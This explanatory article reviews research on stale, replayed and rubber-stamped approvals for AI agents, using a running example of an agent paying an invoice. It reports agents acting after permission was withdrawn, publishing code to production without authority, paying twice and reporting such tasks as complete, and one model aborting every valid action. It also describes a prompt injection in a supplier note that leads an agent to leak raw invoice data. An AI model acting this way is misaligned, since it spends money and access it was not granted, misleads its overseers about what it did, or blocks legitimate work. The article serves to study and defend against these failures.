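The high numbers without a signal are partly a result of the design. In 22 of the 36 cases, the agent could not discover the change, and completing the task was bound to be unauthorised. The other 14 cases are more informative because the agent's ordinary reading tools would have revealed the change. The models had read the facts once and mostly didn't read them again. Qwen went ahead in 11 of these 14 cases, Gemma in 13, Sonnet in 9, GPT in 8, and Fable in 6 of the 11 it answered.

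A notice worked well when it arrived in time. In 12 of Qwen's 15 remaining failures, the model had sent the write together with the preparation, before any notice could reach it. The notice also reduced unauthorised completions in pairs of runs that were identical up to the change, from 17 to zero in GPT's 20 pairs and from 32 to eight in Gemma's 32.

The status tool helped only when the model called it. GPT called it after the change in 34 of 36 cases, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none. A company can't assume that its agent will check approvals just because the agent can. The service can send a notice with little extra overhead.

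Neither signal covers a withdrawal that comes after the agent's last check. Relying on the model can also block valid actions. In a narrower experiment, the models were given a validation result and could only commit or abort. GPT committed just four of 215 invalid actions but also aborted all 54 valid ones, because it would not commit without a further check, which the experiment didn't allow.

Ordinary measures of success don't reveal these failures. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and withdrew it just before the first change to the database. Four of the models made the unauthorised change in all three runs, and the official scorer gave them full credit because it checks only the final database. In two coding tasks on OpenHands, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published code to a production system 12 times after the owner had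 withdrawn permission, and all of it passed its tests. When the service checked the permission as part of publishing, none of this code reached production. In 11 of 12 runs, the agent then published to a separate staging system, which it had another approval to use and had been told to use as a fallback.

All the service tasks were synthetic and ran once per condition, and Santos-Grueiro devised the approval policies for the τ-bench and OpenHands tests. The counts show what these models can do wrong under the stated conditions, but not how often agents in use act on stale approvals.

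### Twenty-eight writes with no chance to notice

In the service study, the agent could have reacted to the change. A second experiment used LangChain's approval middleware, which pauses when the model asks to write, shows a person the state at that moment, and executes the write once it is approved, without checking the state again. The facts changed during the pause, and the models had no turn in which to react before the write.

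Five models ran five cases each, and 23 of the 25 runs reached the change. In those runs, LangChain carried out all 28 writes waiting for approval, none of which had valid authority. With Santos-Grueiro's check added, the same 28 writes failed. The 28 unauthorised writes went through because of how the middleware works. A better model would have produced the same result, because the decision to write had already been made.

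After the refusals, the four larger models always reread the ticket before doing anything else. Across 20 runs, they then made 19 authorised writes and no unauthorised ones. After the executor refused a write, the models therefore often needed only a second attempt under a new approval to complete it.

In one case, an approval went stale without any outside change. Each of the five models put two writes into a single message, and both were approved for version 7 of a ticket. The first write created version 8, which made the second approval stale, but LangChain ran the second write anyway. Dana could cause the same problem by approving two payments at once, each based on the account balance shown on her screen.

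Whether that second write was wrong depends on the policy. Santos-Grueiro's policy tied each approval to the whole ticket, so a change to a field nobody had read also led to refusals. Under such a policy, a colleague who corrects a spelling mistake in the invoice notes would stop Dana's payment. In a related test with nine harmless changes, checking only the facts relevant to the action let all nine actions through, while checking one counter for the whole service refused all nine. The only parts of the record that Dana's approval should depend on are the amount, the account and whether the invoice is open.

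### How short a machine's window can be

A short reservation limits how long a withdrawn approval survives, but the executor has to use it before it expires. To find the practical limit, Santos-Grueiro sent bursts of 16 requests, each of which obtained a reservation and then tried to use it. The table gives the share that succeeded:

| Life of the reservation | One client process, separate targets | 16 processes, separate targets | 16 processes, one shared target |
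|---|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | 0 to 0.13% | 95.5 to 96.8% | 6.25% |
| 300 milliseconds | – | about 100% | – |
| 1 second | 98.6 to 98.7% | 100% | 6.25% |
| 10 seconds | 100% | – | 6.25% |

The delay in the first column was in the client, where 16 workers shared one process and a typical reservation waited 342 milliseconds before its worker presented it. The servers were fast, with round trips of about 41 and 32 milliseconds, so the column does not show that 100 milliseconds is too short for the services. When each worker had its own process, the wait fell to about 21 milliseconds. Some of that gain may be due to hardware, because the two columns come from different machines, a desktop computer and cloud servers. Anyone choosing a use window should measure the whole path from issue to use, at the busiest time, and not only the speed of the servers.

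The last column has a different cause. All 16 requests tried to change the same resource, and each reservation named its current version. The first write created a new version, which made the other 15 reservations unusable, so the share was 1 in 16, or 6.25 percent. With four workers it was 1 in 4, or 25 percent. Extending a reservation's lifetime doesn't help once the facts it depends on have changed, and it leaves a withdrawn approval usable for longer. The remedy is to narrow the condition. For 16 payments from one account, the reservation can require a sufficient balance instead of an unchanged one.

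No unauthorised effect occurred in any of these runs. If a reservation expired too early, the request was refused and the client could ask for another reservation. For separate targets, a lifetime of 300 milliseconds was enough for at least 99.69 percent of requests in every repetition. With that lifetime, a withdrawn approval would remain usable for about a third of a second, compared with 64 seconds in the earlier example. The 300-millisecond lifetime applies only to the step between two machines, not to Dana's decision window.

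### Warnings, monitors and shorter gaps

An earlier study measured cheaper defences. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, took 66 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work and judged by hand that 56 could involve a TOCTOU fault, because the agent reads something in one step and relies on it in a later one. They then tried three remedies with GPT-4o, an older model:

| Defence | Result |
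|---|---|
| Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans | Plans with a possible fault fell from 55 to 53 |
| Monitoring the sequence of tool calls | Detected 25% of the faults in reference plans and 14% in the agent's own plans |
| Fusing the reading and acting tools into one | The gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

Rewriting the requests achieved little because they were already specific and left the agent few ways to carry them out. The monitor judged pairs of tools only by their descriptions and did not take into account what the user wanted. With all three defences together, the share of runs with a fault fell from 12 to 8 percent. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from roughly eight to five, which is too small to conclude much from.

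Fusing tools made the largest difference, but simple fusion is impossible when a person must approve the action between reading and acting. The gap between those steps then lasts at least as long as the person takes to approve. Instead, the acting tool can reread the facts after approval and act in the same operation, as Santos-Grueiro's executor does.

Jiang and colleagues tested a similar idea on agents that operate web pages. Their monitor recorded changes to the page while the model was planning, and stopped the agent if it found any just before the action. They ran 14 cases ten times each on one agent framework, and counted a case as a failure if any run went wrong. Without protection, every case failed. Warning the model about page updates in its instructions made no measurable difference. With the monitor, no case failed, and the check added less than 0.05 seconds per action.

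The monitor left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between its last check of the page and the click, because browsers offer no way to do both in one step. Before, the gap was the agent's planning time of around ten seconds, so the monitor shortened it by a factor of about 77. However, harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can also stop the agent. On a busy page, something would almost certainly change during Dana's 388 seconds.

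General warnings failed in both studies, while specific notices worked well in Santos-Grueiro's. The studies used different tasks and models, but a plausible reason is that a model can do little about a warning that something might change, whereas a specific notice identifies what has changed.

### Facts that the check leaves out

In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the service and the scoring program applied the same rule. The finding of zero unauthorised effects on the protected path therefore shows that the check worked as designed, but not that the rule included every relevant fact. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) provides a partial outside test.

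Shu first generated 4,403 cases in which the action, the authority or the surrounding facts had changed since the approval, along with 5,899 in which the approval was still good. Checks that covered different facts produced very different results:

| What the check compared at execution | Invalid actions let through |
|---|---|
| Nothing new, only the original decision | 100% |
| The action alone | 60.5% |
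| The authority and surrounding state alone | 39.0% |
| Both | 0% |

None of the four refused a valid action. The second row fairly represents an approval token with an action digest and no other check at execution, though the exact percentage depends on the mix of changes that Shu generated.

Shu then used a broader set of 2,560 attacks written for another system, *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), which passes security information from one control to the next. Shu's own check, which made no errors on the facts it covered, let 25 percent of these attacks through. A reconstruction of a commit-time check, under the name CommitGuard, let through 44.5 percent. *CONTINUITY* let none through, although this was its own test set. Santos-Grueiro objects that the reconstruction used a different policy and a different executor from the original, and that the attacks include conditions about where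 data came from and how software had transformed it. The objection is reasonable, and making it means accepting Shu's main point that a check can't enforce a fact its policy doesn't mention.

The two designs also miss different changes. When Santos-Grueiro ran *CONTINUITY* on the ticket example, it refused a permit as soon as the owner revoked the approval behind it, whereas a CommitGate reservation would have stayed valid until it expired. But *CONTINUITY* accepted a permit for version 7 of the ticket after the ticket had reached version 8, which CommitGate refuses. In Dana's case, *CONTINUITY* would block a payment as soon as its approval was withdrawn, but it could still pay a withdrawn invoice unless her company's developers had added the invoice's status to the check.

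## Experiments on one approval carried out more than once

An approval can still be current and lead to two payments. Xu and colleagues illustrate this semantic replay with a 500-dollar transfer in which an acknowledgement is lost, the agent asks again, and the issuer makes a second token for the same approval. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) lists automatic retries, parallel tool calls and delegation between agents as ordinary behaviour that undermines the assumption that an authorisation is used exactly once.

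### What a system has to count

Xu and colleagues define an authorisation as a triple:

α = (σ, e, b)

The action identity, σ, covers the user, the operation, all its arguments and the target resource. The confirmation event, e, is one person's answer to one prompt. The budget, b, is the number of times the action may happen. For Dana, σ is the 4,200-euro payment order, e is her tap at 09:06:30, and b is 1. The token's identifier is not part of the triple, so a second token is not a second authorisation.

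The system needs both σ and e. If it counted by action alone, it would refuse a second, identical payment that Dana had separately approved. If it counted by confirmation alone, someone could attach her tap to a different payment. The triple leaves out the session and the executor because, although they restrict where the approval may be used, an agent that crashes and comes back in a new session must not receive a new budget.

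The defence then has to keep three numbers within the budget:

issued uses of α ≤ b
admitted uses of α ≤ b
effects of α ≤ b

A use is issued when the system makes it available and admitted when an executor starts it. An effect is a payment that the bank has made. The bounds on issued uses, admitted uses and effects can each fail separately. In the 500-dollar example, the system issues two uses. If two workers pick up the same token and both pass the check, the system has issued one use but admitted two. If one admitted payment reaches the bank twice and the bank pays both times, only the bound on effects fails.

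### From the confirmation to the payment

CapLease is Xu and colleagues' program for enforcing these bounds. It comes into play after another component has decided that the agent may take the action at all. For Dana's payment, it works like this:

1. The issuer computes σ from the complete payment order and checks that Dana's confirmation was for this action and budget. It then looks for a record with the same σ and e. If there is none, it creates one in the state ISSUED. If there is one, it returns that record and adds no budget.
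2. The executor checks the approval's validity period and its own right to use it. In one indivisible step, it changes the state from ISSUED to PREPARED, which also fixes the idempotency key.
3. The executor sends the payment order to the bank with that key.
4. The bank returns a receipt containing the key. The executor passes the receipt to the ledger, which checks the key and changes the state to COMMITTED.

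The idempotency key is

k = H(ν ‖ j ‖ tool)

where H is a hash function, ν is the record's permanent identifier, and j says which of the b uses this is. A retry of the same use therefore always has the same key, whichever token or session it comes from.

The executor has to record PREPARED before it contacts the bank because the company's ledger and the bank can't share a transaction. If the executor crashes just after sending the order, the record is still PREPARED when it restarts, which doesn't show whether the bank has paid. The executor therefore sends the same order again with the same key. The bank returns the earlier result if it has already paid, and otherwise pays now.

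| Failure | What stops it |
|---|---|
| The agent asks for a new token after a lost acknowledgement | Only one record may exist for each σ and e |
| Someone presents a spent token again | The record is no longer in ISSUED |
| Two workers start the payment together | Only one can change ISSUED to PREPARED |
| The executor crashes after the bank has paid | The retry uses the same key, and the bank recognises it |
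| Another executor presents Dana's approval | The record names the permitted executor |

An agent may also hand the payment to a second agent. CapLease then takes the second agent's use out of the first one's budget, so they can't both spend it.

### How often agents ask again

Xu and colleagues gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions and made the outcome of each action uncertain in one of four ways. They ran every combination three times, which gives

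3 × 282 × 4 × 3 = 10,152 trajectories

In 4,036 of them, or 39.8 percent, the agent asked for an equivalent action again.

| What happened after the first request | Trajectories with an equivalent repeat |
|---|---|
| The acknowledgement was lost | 58% |
| The call timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
| The agent delegated the task or restarted | 24% |

The researchers induced an uncertain outcome in every trajectory, and each of the four kinds appeared equally often. The 39.8 percent is the average of the four rows, so it would change with a different mix. It is not an estimate of how often agents repeat payments in normal use. If one acknowledgement in 1,000 went missing, the 58 percent rate would produce about 58 repeat requests in 100,000 payments, or one or two a year for a company making 2,400 payments annually.

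A repeat request also may not lead to a second payment. A baseline that tracked only token identifiers issued a new token for every repeat, but it did so by design. An agent might instead check the account before trying again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured duplicate actions directly by comparing agents' actions with a hidden ledger of completed effects, across 25,930 episodes with simulated billing, email and other services. After a lost acknowledgement, six leading models duplicated the action in 0.5 percent of episodes, because they nearly always checked first. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18 percent.

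The low duplicate rate depends partly on the instructions. Each of Li's tasks ended with a sentence asking the model to perform every action exactly once. Without that sentence, the duplicate rate for faults that a check can resolve rose from 12 to 22 percent across six models, mostly because of the weaker models.

### Why checking first is sometimes useless

The same six leading models duplicated the action in 56 percent of episodes when the original request was still on its way. In Dana's example, the executor's call times out at 09:07:01. The agent checks the account, finds no payment and sends another order. The first order then reaches the bank at 09:08:01, and the bank pays both.

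Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this if the delay has no known limit. Suppose the first order is lost in one case and only late in another. The agent sees the same thing in both cases until the late order arrives. An agent that always completes the payment when the order is lost must eventually send the order again. If the late order takes longer than that to arrive, the agent pays twice.

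Waiting before checking works if the maximum delay is known and short. With a fixed 90-second delay, a program that waited 120 seconds before checking avoided duplicates and completed the task in 99 percent of episodes. When delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even a program that waited an hour succeeded in only 84 percent of episodes, and the average episode took about 50 minutes.

Idempotency keys worked better because the agent no longer needed to know what had happened to the first request. When Li changed the simulated services so that every write accepted a key, duplicates from late requests fell from 61 to 9 percent in four models, and duplicates from requests that the network delivered twice fell from 74 to 7 percent.

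The remaining duplicates show why the executor, not the model, should set the key. None of the 432 retries that used the original key after a late request caused a duplicate. In another 56 cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68 percent of those retries caused a duplicate. In two cases, the model changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1", and both retries caused duplicates. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) also describes the opposite mistake, in which two different actions share a key and the system refuses the second as a duplicate. That error is visible, whereas a double payment may go unnoticed. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported completing the task in 90 percent of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate.

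### Single-use grants against a lasting record

Xu and colleagues then compared several controls on 282 workflows. Each workflow included an unauthorised first action, a change to the arguments, a request for a new token and a second use of the old one. The table shows how often the failure occurred under each control.

| Control | Unauthorised first action | Changed arguments | New token for the same approval | Same token used twice |
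|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority checks alone | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Counting uses alone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Authority checks with CapLease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server Ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Progent, PACT and AIRGuard decide whether an agent may take an action and aren't designed to count how often it does, so their 100 percent in the last two columns reflects a difference in purpose. Because the workflows follow fixed scripts, a column of zeros confirms that a mechanism works as designed but doesn't show how often it would fail in use.

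*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) is the more interesting comparison because its approvals are already single-use and tied to an exact operation. A custodian keeps the user's passwords and keys and acts for the agent without revealing them. For each request, the custodian creates a random value, r, that lasts a few minutes. The user's device signs a hash of r together with the operation. When the signed approval, called a grant, arrives, the custodian marks r as used, even if the grant then fails another check. The grant also contains an expiry time and the number of uses allowed.

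Nobody can redeem that grant twice, but nothing links it to an earlier grant for the same payment. In Xu and colleagues' test, each repeat request received a new grant under the same confirmation. However, in the protocol as Yu and colleagues specify it, the signature covers the new r, so an old signature cannot produce a new grant and a person would have to sign again. A second grant can be issued silently when software signs on the person's behalf, which SUDP allows for agents with delegated authority.

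CapLease can also authorise a payment twice if the approval service treats the agent's retry as a new request and prompts Dana again. She may well tap again, since she has no sign that the first payment went through. Her second tap is a new confirmation event, so the ledger correctly creates a second authorisation. Xu and colleagues therefore require that retries of one confirmation request return the same event. The approval service should look for an existing record before it prompts anyone and, if it finds one, tell Dana that she has already approved this payment and that its outcome is unknown.

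### An ordinary ledger did equally well

CapLease gives the executor a signed document that lists the action, the budget and the validity period. Xu and colleagues also built a plainer version, Server Ledger, which keeps those details on a server and gives the executor only a reference to the record. Both versions use the same states, uniqueness rule and idempotency keys.

Both designs passed all ten kinds of test on the 282 actions, including reused confirmations, eight workers competing for one approval, delegation through two levels, and 28,200 races between a withdrawal and the start of an action. The protection comes from the lasting record, and the signed document adds none against replay. A company with one approval service and one database can get the same result from a table with a uniqueness rule on the action and the confirmation. A signed document may still be convenient when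 the executor belongs to another organisation and needs to inspect what it has received.

The record also has to survive crashes, so the researchers killed and restarted processes in 12,000 runs covering 12 points in the sequence. No spent approval became usable again, and no run admitted more uses than the budget allowed. Provided the receiving service honoured the key, no effect happened twice. In separate tests with budgets of one, two, five and ten, every legitimate use went through, so the safety results did not come from refusing everything. The ledger steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

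### When the receiving service ignores the key

The first two bounds depend only on the company's own ledger, but the third also depends on the bank. If the bank ignores the key k, it treats a retry after a crash as another payment order. Xu and colleagues confirmed this with a service that did not recognise keys. The service repeated the effect when a crash came after the effect but before the receipt, even though the ledger had issued and admitted only one use.

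With such a bank, the executor can check what happened before it sends anything again. Song Xu, who is not one of the CapLease researchers, tested how much this check matters when duplicates are impossible in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026). In each of 100 simulated crashes, the target had already changed but the agent's software had not recorded the change. The software could not tell whether the action had happened in any of the 100 cases without the check, but resolved them all with it.

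The full system with enquiries and sealed records ran at about a seventh the speed of the simplest one. When the researcher made evidence storage fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved, because the software did not mark an action as complete without its evidence. The thousands of trials reuse 24 constructed cases, so they are better evidence of how the mechanism works than of how often it is needed.

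An enquiry still can't find an order that is in transit. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) covers the related case in which the company wants to abandon the first attempt and start another with a new key. If Dana's bank accepts the order but leaves it pending for a day, a replacement is dangerous because the original could still go through. Even if the company cancels its own retry, AID-Guard keeps the approval reserved for the first attempt until the provider certifies that the attempt had no effect and that the provider will reject the order if it arrives later. AID-Guard then releases the approval or allows one replacement.

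Tong and colleagues tested this with test accounts at Stripe, a payment company, and Resend, an email service. In 40 trials, they cancelled a first attempt and then allowed one replacement, and no duplicates occurred. In ten more trials, they crashed the software after Stripe had cancelled an attempt but before the company using the software had recorded the cancellation. After restarting, the software refused a replacement until it had checked with Stripe. In 30 races between completing and cancelling a payment, the cancellation always took effect first, so the races did not test what happens when the payment completes first.

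In one experiment, removing AID-Guard's single-use rule caused no extra effects, because the provider's idempotency check caught the repeats. A company could therefore test a broken approval system against such a provider and find nothing wrong. The fault would appear only when the company connected a provider without idempotency keys.

### Recognising two calls as the same action

All of this assumes that the ledger can match a retry to the original call. Language models rarely write the same call the same way twice. One call may give the amount as "4200" and the next as "4,200.00", or put the fields in another order. Standardising the order and spacing of the fields is not enough, because the software also needs rules for which differences matter for each tool.

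Xu and colleagues tested how well tool calls with the same effect could be recognized as equivalent. They used 27 high-risk tools, with 324 pairs of calls that had the same effect and 324 pairs that did not. Rules written for each tool reduced the number of equivalent pairs that went unrecognized from 45 (13.9 percent) to three (0.9 percent). The rules did not match any of the pairs with different effects.

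If the ledger fails to recognise a retry, it treats the retry as a new action that Dana's confirmation doesn't cover. She will probably be prompted again, and she will pay twice if she approves. If the ledger confuses two different actions, her approval of one could authorise payment for the other without her knowledge. CapLease rejects calls it can't classify, which is the safer choice for payments.

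Tong and colleagues found that strict matching can stop agents from completing harmless tasks. When every argument was fixed in advance and each approval could be used only once, one model completed 20 of 48 harmless tasks, down from 41, and another completed 25, down from 42. Of 38 tasks that failed only with the protection on, 33 failed because the agent used a permitted function with arguments that didn't match, though some of those differences may have been harmless.

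*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes the key from selected fields of the call. Differences in irrelevant fields then don't change the key, but the developer must select every field that matters. If the selection omits the invoice number, two invoices from one supplier for the same amount produce the same key, and the service returns the result of the first payment without paying the second invoice.

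A mistake in the tool's description can bypass the ledger altogether. Xu and colleagues ran 9,584 attack cases and introduced one error at a time into the information that their system trusted:

| Error | Unsafe actions that went through |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A tool that changes something was labelled read-only | 97.1% |
| Outside content was labelled as coming from the user | 94.1% |
| The organisation's policy was missing | 1.5% |

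The ledger counts only the actions that reach it. If a developer mislabels a payment tool as read-only, the software does not request approval, and the ledger does not count the payment. Signing tool descriptions prevents later tampering, and in a separate test it defeated all 27 attempts to downgrade a tool's risk. However, it does not correct a description that was already wrong when signed.

### What an expiry time adds

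The validity period in CapLease's record limits the harm from a forgotten or stolen approval, but it does little against semantic replay, because agents usually retry within seconds or minutes.

Suppose the issuer has no lasting record and the agent retries once a minute from 09:06:31. Even if every new token inherits the 09:21:30 deadline of Dana's approval, 15 payments fit into the window:

15 × 4,200 = 63,000 euros

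A two-minute window would still allow two executions. If each new token starts another 15 minutes, there is no limit. Xu and colleagues avoid this by attaching the validity period to the record, so requesting a new token doesn't extend it.

The deadline should block new payments but still allow enquiries and retries with the original key for a payment the executor has already started. If the executor crashes at 09:21:00 with the record in PREPARED, it must still be able to check at 09:30 whether the bank paid.

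A deadline is more useful if the bank enforces it too. If the bank refuses to execute this order after 09:21:30, an order still in transit then can no longer cause a payment. Once the account shows every payment made up to the deadline, a payment missing from it was not made, and the company can safely prepare a new request. This gives the agent the known limit that Li's proof requires. An expiry time checked only by the company's executor does not provide that limit, because the order may already have been sent when the time passes.

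Idempotency keys also expire. According to Tong and colleagues, Resend keeps them for 24 hours, which is also the default in *Agent-First Tool API*. Suppose Dana's executor sends an order on Friday at 17:00, crashes, and restarts on Monday at 08:00. It finds the record in PREPARED and retries with the correct key, 63 hours after the first attempt. A bank that deletes keys after 24 hours would treat this as a new order and pay again. The executor therefore needs a time limit for automatic retries that is shorter than the time the bank keeps keys. After that limit, it has to ask the bank what happened to Friday's order.

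## What studies of people show about approval prompts

A confirmation step stops only the wrong requests that the approver refuses, and no nonce or deadline can raise the share refused. Suppose Dana's approval is a minute old, works only once and covers exactly one payment. If she would have tapped "approve" whatever the screen showed, the executor can verify her approval even though she didn't really make a decision. Researchers measure the share of wrong requests that people refuse by showing them such requests and counting the refusals.

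### Account numbers that changed on the way to the bank

Banks have often confirmed online payments by text message. The bank sends the customer a code, along with the account number and amount in the payment request it received, and the customer copies the code into the web page to approve. If malicious software on the customer's computer has changed the account number, the message shows the changed number and the code is valid for that payment. The cryptography has worked correctly, so only the customer can notice that the money is going to the wrong account.

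In *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008) had participants confirm payments by text message and altered the destination account in some of them to see whether participants would notice. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) summarises results from this experiment, reporting that 21 percent of the attacks succeeded when half the digits had changed and 61 percent when only one digit in eight had.

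*Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs* (Alhanahnah and Chadwick, 2016) reports a sample of 92 people. Even if all 92 faced the one-digit change, the 61 percent figure could be off by about ten points in either direction. The 21 percent figure is more realistic for theft, because a thief is very unlikely to control an account whose number differs from the intended one by a single digit.

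Few replications have been published. One reason may be that banks keep their own research closed, as Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen (2016) point out in *Towards a Virtual Bank for Evaluating Security Aspects*. They designed a simulated bank so that outsiders could run such experiments. The closest thing to a repeat of the 2008 study is a pair of trials by Alhanahnah and Chadwick, which tested whether reading the payment aloud helps.

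In the first trial, ten students each entered five payments from a printed sheet and confirmed them on a simulated security device. The bank's server changed one digit of one account number. Seven of the ten missed the change when the device only displayed the payment, and four missed it when the device also spoke the details. All ten used the silent device first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

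The second trial recruited people online and paid them small sums. The researchers accepted only 413 of 2,249 submissions. Many of the rejected ones contained wrong payments or came from people who had refused all five payments, apparently to finish sooner. Among the 413, 12 percent of those with the silent device spotted the altered payment, compared with 33 percent of those who also heard it. These rates are lower than in 2008, even though many participants saw changes to several digits. The researchers suspect that many participants accepted everything without looking, but they can't tell from their data who did that and who looked but missed the change.

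Both groups of researchers concluded that people should not have to do the comparison. Alzomai and colleagues proposed that the phone photograph the computer screen, read the payment from the picture and compare it with the bank's message. *IntegriScreen* (2020) tested a related phone app that monitors what the user enters on the computer and warns about changes. Participants in its small preliminary study caught 51 of 56 simulated changes with no training in what to look for. The attacks differed from those in the 2008 study, so the two detection rates are not directly comparable.

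Alhanahnah and Chadwick preferred a device that German banks already used. The customer retypes part of the payment details into the device, which calculates a code from them. If the bank has received different details, the code doesn't match and the bank refuses the payment. This protects even an inattentive customer, as long as she copies the details from her invoice. On a device with an "accept" button, she could approve a theft by pressing the button without checking the details.

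Dana's position is worse than that of a bank customer, because she has nothing to compare the screen with until she opens the invoice.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

The largest experiment on agent approvals comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent it tested, Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, used the agent in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. The study changed only the text on the screen, so no dangerous command ran.

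Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, an automated check that examines each action before it runs, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. The published totals and the two counts of disagreement are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
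| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers refused 13.6 percent of all the commands but only 5 percent of the 116 that the classifier had let through, so the two checks tended to miss the same commands.

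Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who saw it late may include more people who had been clicking quickly from the start, and the number of prompts would explain only part of the fall.

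With this many testers, chance could move the 13.6 percent by only about two points. The classifier's result is more open to doubt. Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier, and it published the figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. It doesn't say how many different commands the test used, and if there were only a few, the 89 percent rests on a few distinct judgements. It also gives no rate of false alarms, without which the score can't show whether the classifier is useful, since a program that blocked every command would score 100 percent. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, reported that about a tenth of its sessions included a block, but that figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones.

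The human result is harder to dismiss, even though Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish a low number. The testers' task was easy, and the 14 percent rate would still be poor after correcting for a modest error in the method.

### Why 97 percent approval is weak evidence

In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic reads this as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to establish that. It also depends on how many requests deserve approval, and most commands in a coding session are routine.

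Suppose an agent sends 1,000 requests, of which one is dangerous and 30 are harmless but unwanted. A developer who refuses all 31 has an approval rate of 96.9 percent, while one who refuses the 30 unwanted requests but approves the dangerous one has a rate of 97.0 percent. That difference is too small to tell the careful reviewer from the careless one. The planted command was necessary to see what people do when the right answer is known to be "no".

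When Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject it 39 percent of the time, so the same people do refuse when a question is worth their attention. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they see danger in it. Many users also avoid the individual prompts. By Anthropic's count, 62 percent have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off.

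*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found the same habit among 290 reports about agents and users' files. The user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. Of those, 80 involved users who had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session, and 31 involved prompts that had not given the user enough information to judge the action (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but permits whatever code is in that file. The reports come from cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

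*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's measurements of deployed agents, in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Experience therefore doesn't simply make people careless. These users supervise the run as a whole, which a count of approved prompts doesn't measure.

Evidence from older security warnings is just as mixed. Wang and colleagues write that users click through more than 90 percent of browser warnings about insecure connections. Alhanahnah and Chadwick cite a large field study in which about a third of users clicked through Firefox's insecure-connection warnings and a tenth clicked through its warnings about malicious sites. The rates vary too much between warnings to speak of one natural rate at which people ignore prompts.

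### Screens that show the consequence

A reviewer can read a prompt carefully and still approve the wrong thing, because the prompt may leave out the fact that matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to Dana's work. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

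The researchers compared four approval screens. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact arguments. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but displayed the combined effect above the buttons. In the invoice case, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, with links to the supporting events. It did not indicate whether this broke the user's rule.

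Eighty unpaid volunteers took part, 20 for each screen. Each made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| With exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| With instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| With combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

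Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The study was designed to test the last step, from the log to the stated consequence, and the effect of that step remains uncertain. After adjustment, the difference was 7.9 percentage points in favour of the new screen, with a 95 percent credible interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The result therefore favours the new screen but is compatible with no benefit. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and they call it exploratory.

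The new screen made no difference to how often reviewers approved violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps. With both the log and the stated consequence, they approved 7 of 30 such requests. The study also did not include wrong or incomplete consequence statements. Reviewers who learn to rely on the statement might miss more violations when it is mistaken, and Hossain and colleagues propose testing this next.

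The equivalent for Dana would be a line such as "This pays an account that the supplier has never used before", with a link to the earlier invoices. A digest covers the account number but not its history, which the approval service would have to look up itself.

### Response times and time pressure

The medians in the table are rare measurements of people deciding on agent requests, but the participants were already sitting at the screen. Dana's 388 seconds also include the time before she picked up her phone, which could easily be most of the total. There seems to be no published measurement of how long the owners of unattended agents take to answer, so designers who need that figure have to get it from their company's own approval records.

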